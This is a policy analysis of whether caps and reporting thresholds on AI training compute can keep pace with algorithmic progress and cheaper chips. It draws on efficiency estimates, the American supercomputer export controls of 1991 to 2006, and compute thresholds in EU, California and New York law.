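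Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the whole gain in training efficiency since 2012. Most of the individual changes they tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributed a factor of 2.6.

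The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023. The two advances that depend on scale account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade. The main weakness is the extrapolation, because the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget.

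If the advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so growth measured against that baseline is zero. Nobody invents anything between one model and the next, so all of the 63% comes from larger training runs.

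A fixed cap would stop this part of the growth. Once developers have adopted the best known methods at 10^24 operations, f(C) stays constant, and further gains must come from new ideas, better data or better post-training. Efficiency would then improve more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But developers would keep the gains they already had, because MIRI's cap is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold advantage.

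Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, while Barnett expects little effect from caps alone. Both can be partly right, because Barnett counts ideas and Gundlach and colleagues measure their value. The transformer was among the innovations on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop, but most of its value came from larger training runs. A cap would do little to stop someone from finding a similar innovation, but it would limit how much developers who comply with the cap gain from it.

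Nobody has measured progress at a fixed 10^24 operations. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57 times a year comes closest in method, because they compared old and new techniques at the same compute budget. But that budget was a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap, and the data improvements they studied may matter less for larger models.

Distillation could make progress much faster at first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, so developers under MIRI's cap could learn from models trained with a hundred times more compute than the cap allows. A ban on new large runs wouldn't stop this if the old models stayed in use. But Ho points out that distillation doesn't let developers surpass the best existing models. Legal models might therefore improve quickly for a few years and then more slowly as they approached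 the strongest models from before the cap.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

The table shows how far a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall in three years to keep the best legal model at its present level, for each of six estimates of algorithmic progress. The last column shows how long one H100, running at half its rated 8-bit speed, would take to complete the largest legal run.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain each year | Cap after three years | Time on one H100 |
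|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, fixed small budget | 1.57 times | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, to 2023 | 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 14 months |
| Ho, best guess in 2026 | 10 times | 10^21 | 12 days |
| Scher, median | 16 times | 2.4 × 10^20 | 3 days |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^18 | 77 minutes |

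After three years at the slowest rate, the authorities would still be looking for clusters of chips, while at the fastest rate anyone could break the law by renting a single chip for an afternoon. Legislators might choose the traditional rate and lower the cap by a factor of three each year. If the true rate is a factor of 10 a year, the effective compute of the best legal model would still grow 37-fold in three years. If the true rate is 1.57, it would shrink by a factor of seven, and the law would gradually ban models that were legal and presumably safe when it began.

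The cap would probably not have to fall quite as fast as the table implies, because lowering it also pushes developers back to smaller training runs, where new methods that depend on scale help less. The size of this effect depends on what kind of advances researchers make after the law takes effect, which nobody can know in advance.

### Sudden advances

An average yearly rate also doesn't show when the gains occurred. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). Their central estimate equals nearly two years of progress. Sanderson and colleagues put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 50, based on the original translation experiments. Gundlach and colleagues think progress generally consists of long periods of small refinements and an occasional design change that matters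 far more.

Suppose a treaty lowers the cap by a factor of three every January and someone then makes an algorithmic advance worth a factor of 7.2. The schedule takes 1.8 years to make up for it, or three and a half years if the advance is at the top of the confidence interval. During that time, developers can legally train models that the cap was meant to prevent, and lowering the cap later doesn't remove those models. In years when algorithms hardly improve, the cap keeps falling anyway, so it bans weaker and weaker models.

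Legislators could build in a margin by starting with a lower cap. To absorb one advance the size of the transformer, they would have to start at 1.4 × 10^23 operations instead of 10^24, or at 2.2 × 10^22 to cover the top of the interval. From the first day, the lower cap would ban a lot of training that is harmless with existing methods, and a second large advance would still make the cap too high.

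A regulator could instead lower the cap after each advance, but it would have to notice the advance in time. The transformer's inventors used only 4 × 10^19 operations in total, far below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft requires developers to declare a run. An advance that depends on scale can also look unimpressive in small experiments, and developers can keep their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. A regulator who relied on published methods could set the cap far too high for the most efficient company.

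In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a much more efficient approach to AI could make compute thresholds obsolete. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, unlike, for example, a government's refusal to admit inspectors.

### AI systems as researchers

Most of the data behind these rates date from when people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do some of it, and their experiments can be very small. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra look for more efficient ways to train a language model. Each search allowed up to 100 ten-minute experiments on one A100. The original training program used about 10^17 operations in ten minutes, so a full search took roughly 10^19, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap.

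The best search reduced the operations per token from 239 million to 52 million while keeping the model's error below a set limit. The saving in total compute may be smaller, because a lighter model can process more tokens in ten minutes. Chen and colleagues then gave the discoveries to a new search and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its training error was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program with the same total number of operations. The discoveries therefore still helped in a somewhat longer run, but an hour is far too short to show whether they would help at 10^24 operations.

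METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers overall progress in capabilities, which comes partly from larger training runs. If algorithmic efficiency alone improved twice as fast, a threefold gain each year would become a ninefold one.

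Anthropic faced no cap, so it is unclear how much of the acceleration would remain under one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments quickly cancels out the benefit of more research labour. But Davidson adds that progress might be much slower if training runs couldn't grow, because many algorithms may only help at a larger scale.

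AI systems are also still weak at research that requires judgment. In tests for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness may not protect a cap for long, since much efficiency research is easy to check. An agent can change the training data or the model's design, train a small model and see whether the error falls.

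Under a cap on training, companies could still run thousands of copies of an existing model to do this research. Governments could restrict the research directly, but, as Barnett notes in the 2026 paper, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the work.

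## American export controls on supercomputers, 1991 to 2006

No government has yet kept a cap on training compute in force while computing got cheaper. The closest precedent is the American export control on supercomputers, which required makers to get a licence to sell computers abroad if they were faster than a set limit. Between 1994 and 2002 the government raised the limit seven times, to nearly a thousand times its original level, because ordinary business computers kept reaching it.

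### The unit and the licence

The United States wanted to keep hostile countries from using its computers to develop weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. From 1984 it controlled exports together with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers. According to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the American government, the two countries at first listed about ten machines by name. In June 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

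Officials could calculate a computer's MTOPS without running a program, by taking the theoretical speed of its processors and adjusting it for the length of the numbers they handled. One MTOPS was roughly a million floating-point operations per second, so the limit of 195 was only a little above the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

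Above the limit, the conditions depended on the destination. Close allies such as Britain faced few requirements, while other buyers had to submit a security plan, which could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, and restrictions on who could use it. The government generally refused licences for countries such as Iran. Safeguards could make a machine useless to most researchers. India's weather bureau installed a Cray in 1986 under conditions that kept the country's scientists from using it, and Indian institutes responded by building supercomputers from processors they could buy freely.

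In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan no longer needed licences, while countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost nothing. For a third tier that included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, the limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. So a licence requirement worked like a ban for some countries and more like a reporting threshold for others.

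### Seven increases in eight years

The table shows the general limit up to 1994 and the limit for the third tier from 1996. Dates are those of the rule or the President's announcement.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary machines near or above the old limit |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | (first limit in this unit) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Engineering workstations |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians | Business servers at 4,000 to 5,000 |
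| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilians | Widely used business computers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians | Mass-produced servers and workstations |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both | Four-processor servers at 24,000, due that autumn |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Eight-processor servers at 26,000, due in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers at almost 190,000, from one maker |

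The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) first raised the limit, after complaints from companies that had never thought of themselves as supercomputer makers. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics early in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, now exceeded it. The administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would agree only to 1,500.

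By 1999, home computers were approaching the export limits. In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) said that an inexpensive desktop now matched a supercomputer that had once filled a room. The Arms Control Association put a desktop with Intel's Pentium III at about 1,300 MTOPS, nearly seven times the 1991 limit and about two-thirds of the limit then in force for Chinese or Russian military buyers.

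The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined most of the later increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how officials arrived at 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected one of 6,100 by the autumn. A server with four of those would reach about 24,000. Officials also expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 to be common early in 2001, so they set the limit slightly higher. Five months later, in January 2001, Clinton announced the next increase, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put into law.

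The limit rose by an average factor of about 2.4 a year between February 1994 and March 2002, much faster than the price-performance of AI chips improves now. Better processors explain only part of the rise. Manufacturers had also started putting many processors into one ordinary server, and Goodman and colleagues found that the performance of such machines had grown a hundredfold in three years.

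The last increase in the MTOPS limit came before the servers used to justify it were widely available. Industry representatives had told the government that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002, and the President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing one. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Officials had not formally studied foreign supply or independently checked the forecast.

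Even so, ordinary computers eventually passed most of the old limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many would have needed a licence for export to China. Current controls on AI chips face a similar problem. CSET's *A Growing Yard* identifies 13 of Intel's general-purpose server processors that may need a licence for export to China.

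In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a new measure of computer performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, which is a trillion of these operations per second after an adjustment. The United States had adopted the measure by June 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The old measure had become unreliable because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. As a result, two computers with the same rating could differ in actual performance by a factor of two.

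### The Stanford test

Goodman and colleagues worked out when an export limit makes sense. Some dangerous use must need a powerful computer, some hostile country must be able to pursue that use, and governments must be able to keep the necessary computers out of its hands. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer that governments can no longer control, and M the lowest speed needed for any dangerous use that still lies above U. Then a limit L is worth having if

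U ≤ L ≤ M.

If the export limit is below the speed of machines that anyone can get, officials spend their time on those machines. If the limit is above the minimum speed needed for a dangerous use, companies may freely export machines fast enough for that use.

To estimate U, the researchers considered a computer's size and price, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics, for example, had shipped several thousand of its Challenge servers, many through dealers, and a buyer could start with a small version below the limit and add processors without the company's help. The researchers generally assumed that a machine became uncontrollable two years after it first went on sale, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. To estimate M, they asked people who did the military work how small a computer they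 could use.

In mid-1995 they put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military uses, including the development of sonar and some kinds of radar, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a second group, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test in 1995. Once U reached 7,500, no limit could keep the computers for the first group out of a hostile country. Keeping the limit at 7,000 would only burden exporters, so the sensible response was to stop trying to control those computers and raise the limit to between 7,500 and 10,000. If U exceeded the second group as well, the limit would have to rise again. If U exceeded every dangerous use, no limit would pass the test and the controls would have no purpose.

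The original reasons for the controls had largely disappeared by 1995, because a country could by then do nearly all the basic computing for nuclear weapons and codebreaking on machines whose export could not be controlled. Better algorithms weakened the controls further by reducing the speed that a given use required. But faster computers also made new military uses possible, and some of these at first required speeds well above those of uncontrollable machines.

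Goodman and Wolcott repeated the study with Patrick Homer in 1998. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they found the controls still viable but much weaker. Fast computers had many military uses, but few of these were extremely dangerous, within a hostile country's abilities, and impossible without a computer that governments could control.

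The least certain part of the test is U. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the 1995 study for calling computers uncontrollable without evidence. The study said tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines, but it never calculated what tracking them would cost. GAO's own survey of foreign manufacturers suggested that countries such as China couldn't readily buy unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. Goodman and colleagues had acknowledged that controllability was partly subjective. A government can keep U lower by spending more on tracking, so the test can't produce a limit until someone decides how much to spend.

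### What the government didn't measure

Officials knew far more about how fast computers were improving than about the harm that exporting faster ones might do. A former official told GAO that the Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 increase because nobody had asked it to. By 1998, the government had still not determined what computer speeds particular countries could use for military purposes other than nuclear weapons. When it raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in 2000, its report to Congress covered 22 of 172 known military uses up to that speed and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security.

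This makes it hard to say whether the increases were mistakes. The government argued, not always convincingly, that certain computers were becoming common, without showing that exporting them was safe. A regulator in charge of a training cap would also be tempted to justify increases by the price of computing, because it is much easier to measure than the danger of a model.

The 1996 changes also made exporters judge for themselves whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million after 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Inspectors could visit an exported computer to check that it was where the buyer had promised, but GAO pointed out that a visit didn't show how it was being used.

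A buyer could also avoid the limit by linking many small computers together. In 2000 GAO reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. An Indian institution that the Commerce Department listed as a risk for weapons programmes was advertising its own clusters. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because a country could buy the parts without a licence.

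Clusters had weaknesses, though. In 1995 the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a large computer, so clusters worked best on problems that split into nearly independent parts. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that clusters didn't match single large machines. GAO warned in 2002 that raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. So the controls probably still hindered some military work after clusters passed the limit, but nobody measured how much.

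### Waiting for Congress

Congress slowed the increases after the shipments to Russia and China. The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials then had ten days to object, and if they did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification threshold, but only six months after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

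Clinton sent such a report on 26 July 1999. The licence limit for civilian buyers rose within days, but the level for notices and the licence limit for military buyers rose only on 23 January 2000. Nine days later he announced another increase, which raised the level for notices to 12,500 MTOPS on 14 August. By then he had already announced an increase to 28,000. The level for notices was due to rise to 28,000 in February 2001, a month after he announced 85,000. It therefore stayed about one revision behind his announcements.

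In the autumn of 2000, a company could sell a server of 24,000 MTOPS to China without a licence, but had to give notice and wait. The law also required the government to inspect every computer above the notice level after delivery. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, about 700 inspections were overdue by January 2002, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. These computers were still on the inspection list because the government had been slow to revise its limits.

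In a White House statement (2000), Clinton asked for the waiting periods to be cut to one month. In January 2001 he supported ending the controls, but he kept them because the law required it. The House of Representatives voted against repeal in May 2003, 217 to 207. Congress had also written MTOPS into the law, so when the Wassenaar countries replaced that unit, it was unclear whether the United States could switch without Congress's approval.

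### From exports to training runs

The Stanford test can be adapted to a training cap. Let D be the number of operations in the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model, and U the number in the largest run that a violator could complete without being caught. A cap can reliably prevent dangerous models only if it is no higher than D and U is below D. Better algorithms reduce D, and cheaper chips raise U.

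Suppose D is 100 times U when the cap begins. If each year algorithmic efficiency triples and hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3, the ratio of D to U shrinks by a factor of 3.9 a year and reaches one after about 3.4 years. If D starts at 10,000 times U, this takes about 6.8 years. Changing the cap doesn't alter these dates, but better enforcement can delay them by reducing U. The calculation assumes that violators' budgets and the authorities' ability to find them stay the same.

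D is much harder to estimate than M was, because no one has built a superintelligence. For M, Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers what computer they needed, since the engineers were already doing the work.

The export controls limited a computer's speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), while a training cap limits the total number of operations. Speed mattered for many military uses because they had deadlines. A computer that detects a missile too late is useless, for example. Training has no such deadline, so a violator with slow hardware can wait longer for the result. But linking computers together wouldn't bring a training run under the cap, because the operations on all of them count towards the total.

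The export controls applied to sales and left Americans free to use computers of any speed in the United States, whereas a training cap would apply to use. Owning chips would remain legal in many cases, so the authorities would need to know what owners were using them for, which inspections of exported computers didn't reveal.

Because a training cap reaches more widely than an export control, it could remain useful after U passed it. If a hostile country could get a computer elsewhere, an export control cost American companies sales and achieved little. A training cap that some people secretly broke would still restrain the largest developers, who have by far the most computing power and whose data centres are hard to hide. The cap would be less useful if one violator could publish a dangerous model for everyone to use.

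Almost all commercial pressure was to raise the export limit. A letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, started the review that led to the limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues had observed that the government tended to postpone reviews until industry complained loudly enough. They recommended a review at least once a year, but three and a half years passed between the increases of 1996 and 1999.

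A training cap would face some of the same pressure. The leading developers would want larger runs from the beginning, and as compute got cheaper, smaller companies would reach the cap in ordinary business, as the workstation makers had. But a government that adopts a cap has presumably decided that some models are too dangerous for its own companies to build. Better algorithms would also give it a reason to lower the cap, and that reason hardly figured in the debate over exports.

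When Congress delayed an increase in the export limit, the stricter rule stayed in force, which mainly led to lost sales and wasted inspections. Delaying a reduction in a training cap would instead keep the looser rule in force. During a six-month delay, the effective compute of the best legal model could grow by a factor of 1.7 if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or by a factor of 3.2 if it improves tenfold every year.

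## Compute thresholds in European and American AI law

All the fixed numbers of operations now in AI law are reporting thresholds, so they provide no evidence of whether a cap would work. They are still useful for studying how a fixed number ages, because American lawmakers have reused the first American figure, 10^26 operations, since it was introduced in October 2023.

| Law | Compute threshold | Additional test | Status in December 2026 |
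|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
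| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The European presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Heim and Koessler explain that the developer must also reduce the risks it finds and protect the model and its computers from attackers.

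The Act allows for the presumption being wrong in either direction. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, so the Commission would have to designate it separately.

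Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, so the Commission has to decide which matters more.

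The Act's definitions give some guidance on where to set the threshold. They tie systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the best models improve, a model has to be more capable to qualify. If developers reach the new standard mainly through larger training runs, the threshold should rise. If they reach it through better algorithms at the same scale, the threshold should stay roughly where it is. A legislature that wanted the law to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger would lower the threshold in the second case.

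The Commission can make the change by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This is much quicker than amending the AI Act.

### Counting the models above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The count seems to date from 2025, so the number is presumably higher now. Epoch AI calculated the compute directly when developers had published a model's size and training data, or the number of chips and the training time. For many other models, it estimated the compute from benchmark scores.

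Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). They estimated how much compute would be available for AI and how much of it would go to training, then divided the training compute among models of different sizes based on trends from 2017 to 2023. They also expect the number of models added above any fixed threshold to increase each year.

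Epoch AI's separate projection for the higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, gives a similar result. The first model above that threshold in its data was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement only modestly supports either forecast, because both rely on records of notable models. Both also probably undercount, since smaller models attract less attention and are less likely to enter such records as the frontier advances.

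Outside estimates of training compute may also be too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute. Estimates based on benchmark scores will be too high for any unusually efficient developer. Epoch AI's projection of 30 models above 10^26 could therefore be too high, but developers keep secret most of the figures needed to check it. The count above 10^25 is less sensitive to this error, because a model trained with half its estimated compute may still be well above that threshold.

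### Raising the line

If the forecasts are roughly right, there will be three to nine times as many models above the European threshold at the end of 2028 as Epoch AI counted. The Commission would need many more people to read notifications, check evaluations and follow up on incidents. If hardware price-performance improves by 30% a year, the cost of a run of 10^25 operations will fall from $8.3 million to $2.2 million by 2031, an amount many ordinary software companies could pay.

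Heim and Koessler add that regulators should raise a threshold if they learn that the models just above it pose little risk. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and accidents. A model that was worrying in 2024 may be much less worrying once hospitals and banks have fixed the security holes it could find.

The regulator's work will probably grow less than the count of models. The forecasts are cumulative, so they include models that developers have already withdrawn. A company can also reuse much of the same safety plan across many models. But the number of new models also rises every year, so the regulator's work would still grow.

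Kumar and Manning forecast that in 2028, nearly half of the models above 10^25 will also be above 10^26. Raising the European threshold tenfold would therefore cut the number of models in scope by only about half. The Commission would also give up automatic oversight of every model between the two levels, which in 2026 included some of the most capable in the world.

### A line that follows the largest model

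Legislators could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning find that such a threshold would capture a fairly stable number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 new ones a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could then plan its staffing, and small firms would stay out of scope as long as the leading firms kept spending more.

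The drawback is that a model doesn't become safer when someone else trains a larger one. Suppose a model was trained with just over a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, and it can help an amateur build a biological weapon. If another company then trains a model with four times the compute of that largest run, the first model drops out of scope. A year later, the compute needed to train it will also cost less, so more people will be able to train a similar model without having to meet the law's requirements.

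A relative threshold also depends on a number that only the leading developer knows. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that, 10^26 FLOP, would exempt most of the Claude models of 2026, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A relative threshold works poorly when leading developers need different amounts of compute for the same capability, as they evidently do.

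The idea makes even less sense for a cap. If no run may exceed the largest one so far, the cap stays permanently fixed at the size of the largest run before the law began. It will be a poor cap if that run happened to be unusually large.

### The American figure of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The Secretary of Commerce was to replace these provisional numbers with technical conditions and keep them up to date.

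At the time, every known model had used less than 10^26 operations in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a few weeks before xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above the general threshold. xAI must have done much of Grok 3's training while the order was in force. The Biden administration also used 10^26 in the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule, to decide which models' parameters needed protection. The Trump administration dropped that rule too.

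The number remained in use in state law. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations avoids a gap in the EU's AI Act, which counts only floating-point operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that SB 1047 also covered fine-tuning a large model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

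Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law for the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same threshold of 10^26. It mostly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the think tank AEI, Bailey defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Because the threshold is itself a detailed rule, the same argument applies to it.

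### A cost test and a revenue test

SB 1047 covered a training run only if it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own chips had no advantage. If q is the number of operations that a dollar buys, the smallest run that the bill covered was

max(10^26, $100 million × q).

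As chips improve, q rises, and eventually the cost test replaces the fixed number as the effective threshold. This has already happened at the 8-bit speed and rental price used for the ten-year calculations above. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million H100-hours. At the average H100 rent of early 2024, $5.78 an hour, it would have cost about $160 million, and the bill would have applied to it. At $2.95 an hour, the price in late November 2026, it costs $83 million and would be exempt.

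The table continues the calculation for ten years. It uses 2026 dollars, which suits SB 1047 because the bill adjusted the $100 million for inflation.

| Year | Growth in price-performance | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run that SB 1047 would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | $83 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2031 | 1.3 times a year | $22 million | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| 2031 | 1.49 times a year | $11 million | 8.8 × 10^26 |
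| 2036 | 1.3 times a year | $6 million | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 2036 | 1.49 times a year | $1.5 million | 6.5 × 10^27 |

By 2036, even at the slower rate, a company could spend $50 million on a run of about 8 × 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the bill. That is eight times the bill's compute threshold, and better algorithms would make the model far more capable than one trained with the same compute today. The cost test would have protected startups, as its supporters intended, but it would also have exempted any large company that trained a cheap model.

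Whether the bill covers a training run also depends on details unrelated to danger. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same 10^26 operations would cost about $207 million in late 2026, so the bill would cover them. In 8-bit arithmetic, the cost in mid-October was $99 million at the median advertised rent, and a slightly worse chip shortage would have raised it enough for the bill to apply.

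SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new board. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million cost condition. Lowering the threshold would therefore have had no effect once falling compute prices made the cost condition the stricter of the two.

SB 53 replaced the cost test with a revenue test. A developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. If the developer's annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million, it must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. An Assembly committee's analysis from July 2025 lists the revenue threshold as $100 million, and a later analysis includes the increase among several concessions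 to the bill's opponents. New York's legislature also switched to the revenue test, after first passing the RAISE Act with a $100 million cost test.

The heavier duties depend on a company's revenue, which doesn't fall when chips get cheaper, so the leading developers can't escape these duties by training more cheaply. Cheaper compute lets more small companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, but these companies have only the lighter duties. The regulator's work therefore grows more slowly than the number of models.

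Revenue is a weak test because it measures a company's ability to handle paperwork, and a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about the company's models. A startup can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. A small company can also publish a dangerous model's parameters, after which the company's size hardly matters. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and leaves this to later legislation.

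A cap on training compute would defeat its purpose if it applied only above a revenue or cost threshold. If a ban on runs above 10^26 operations covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, everyone else could train models of any size. If the ban covered only runs above a set cost, more runs would become exempt as compute got cheaper and more people could afford them.

### How California would revise its number

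California weakened the revision clause as SB 53 went through the legislature. In July 2025, the bill still let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The legislature would have to pass a new law to change them. If it did so in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model trained just under the threshold in 2028 would have nine times the effective compute of one trained just under it in 2026.

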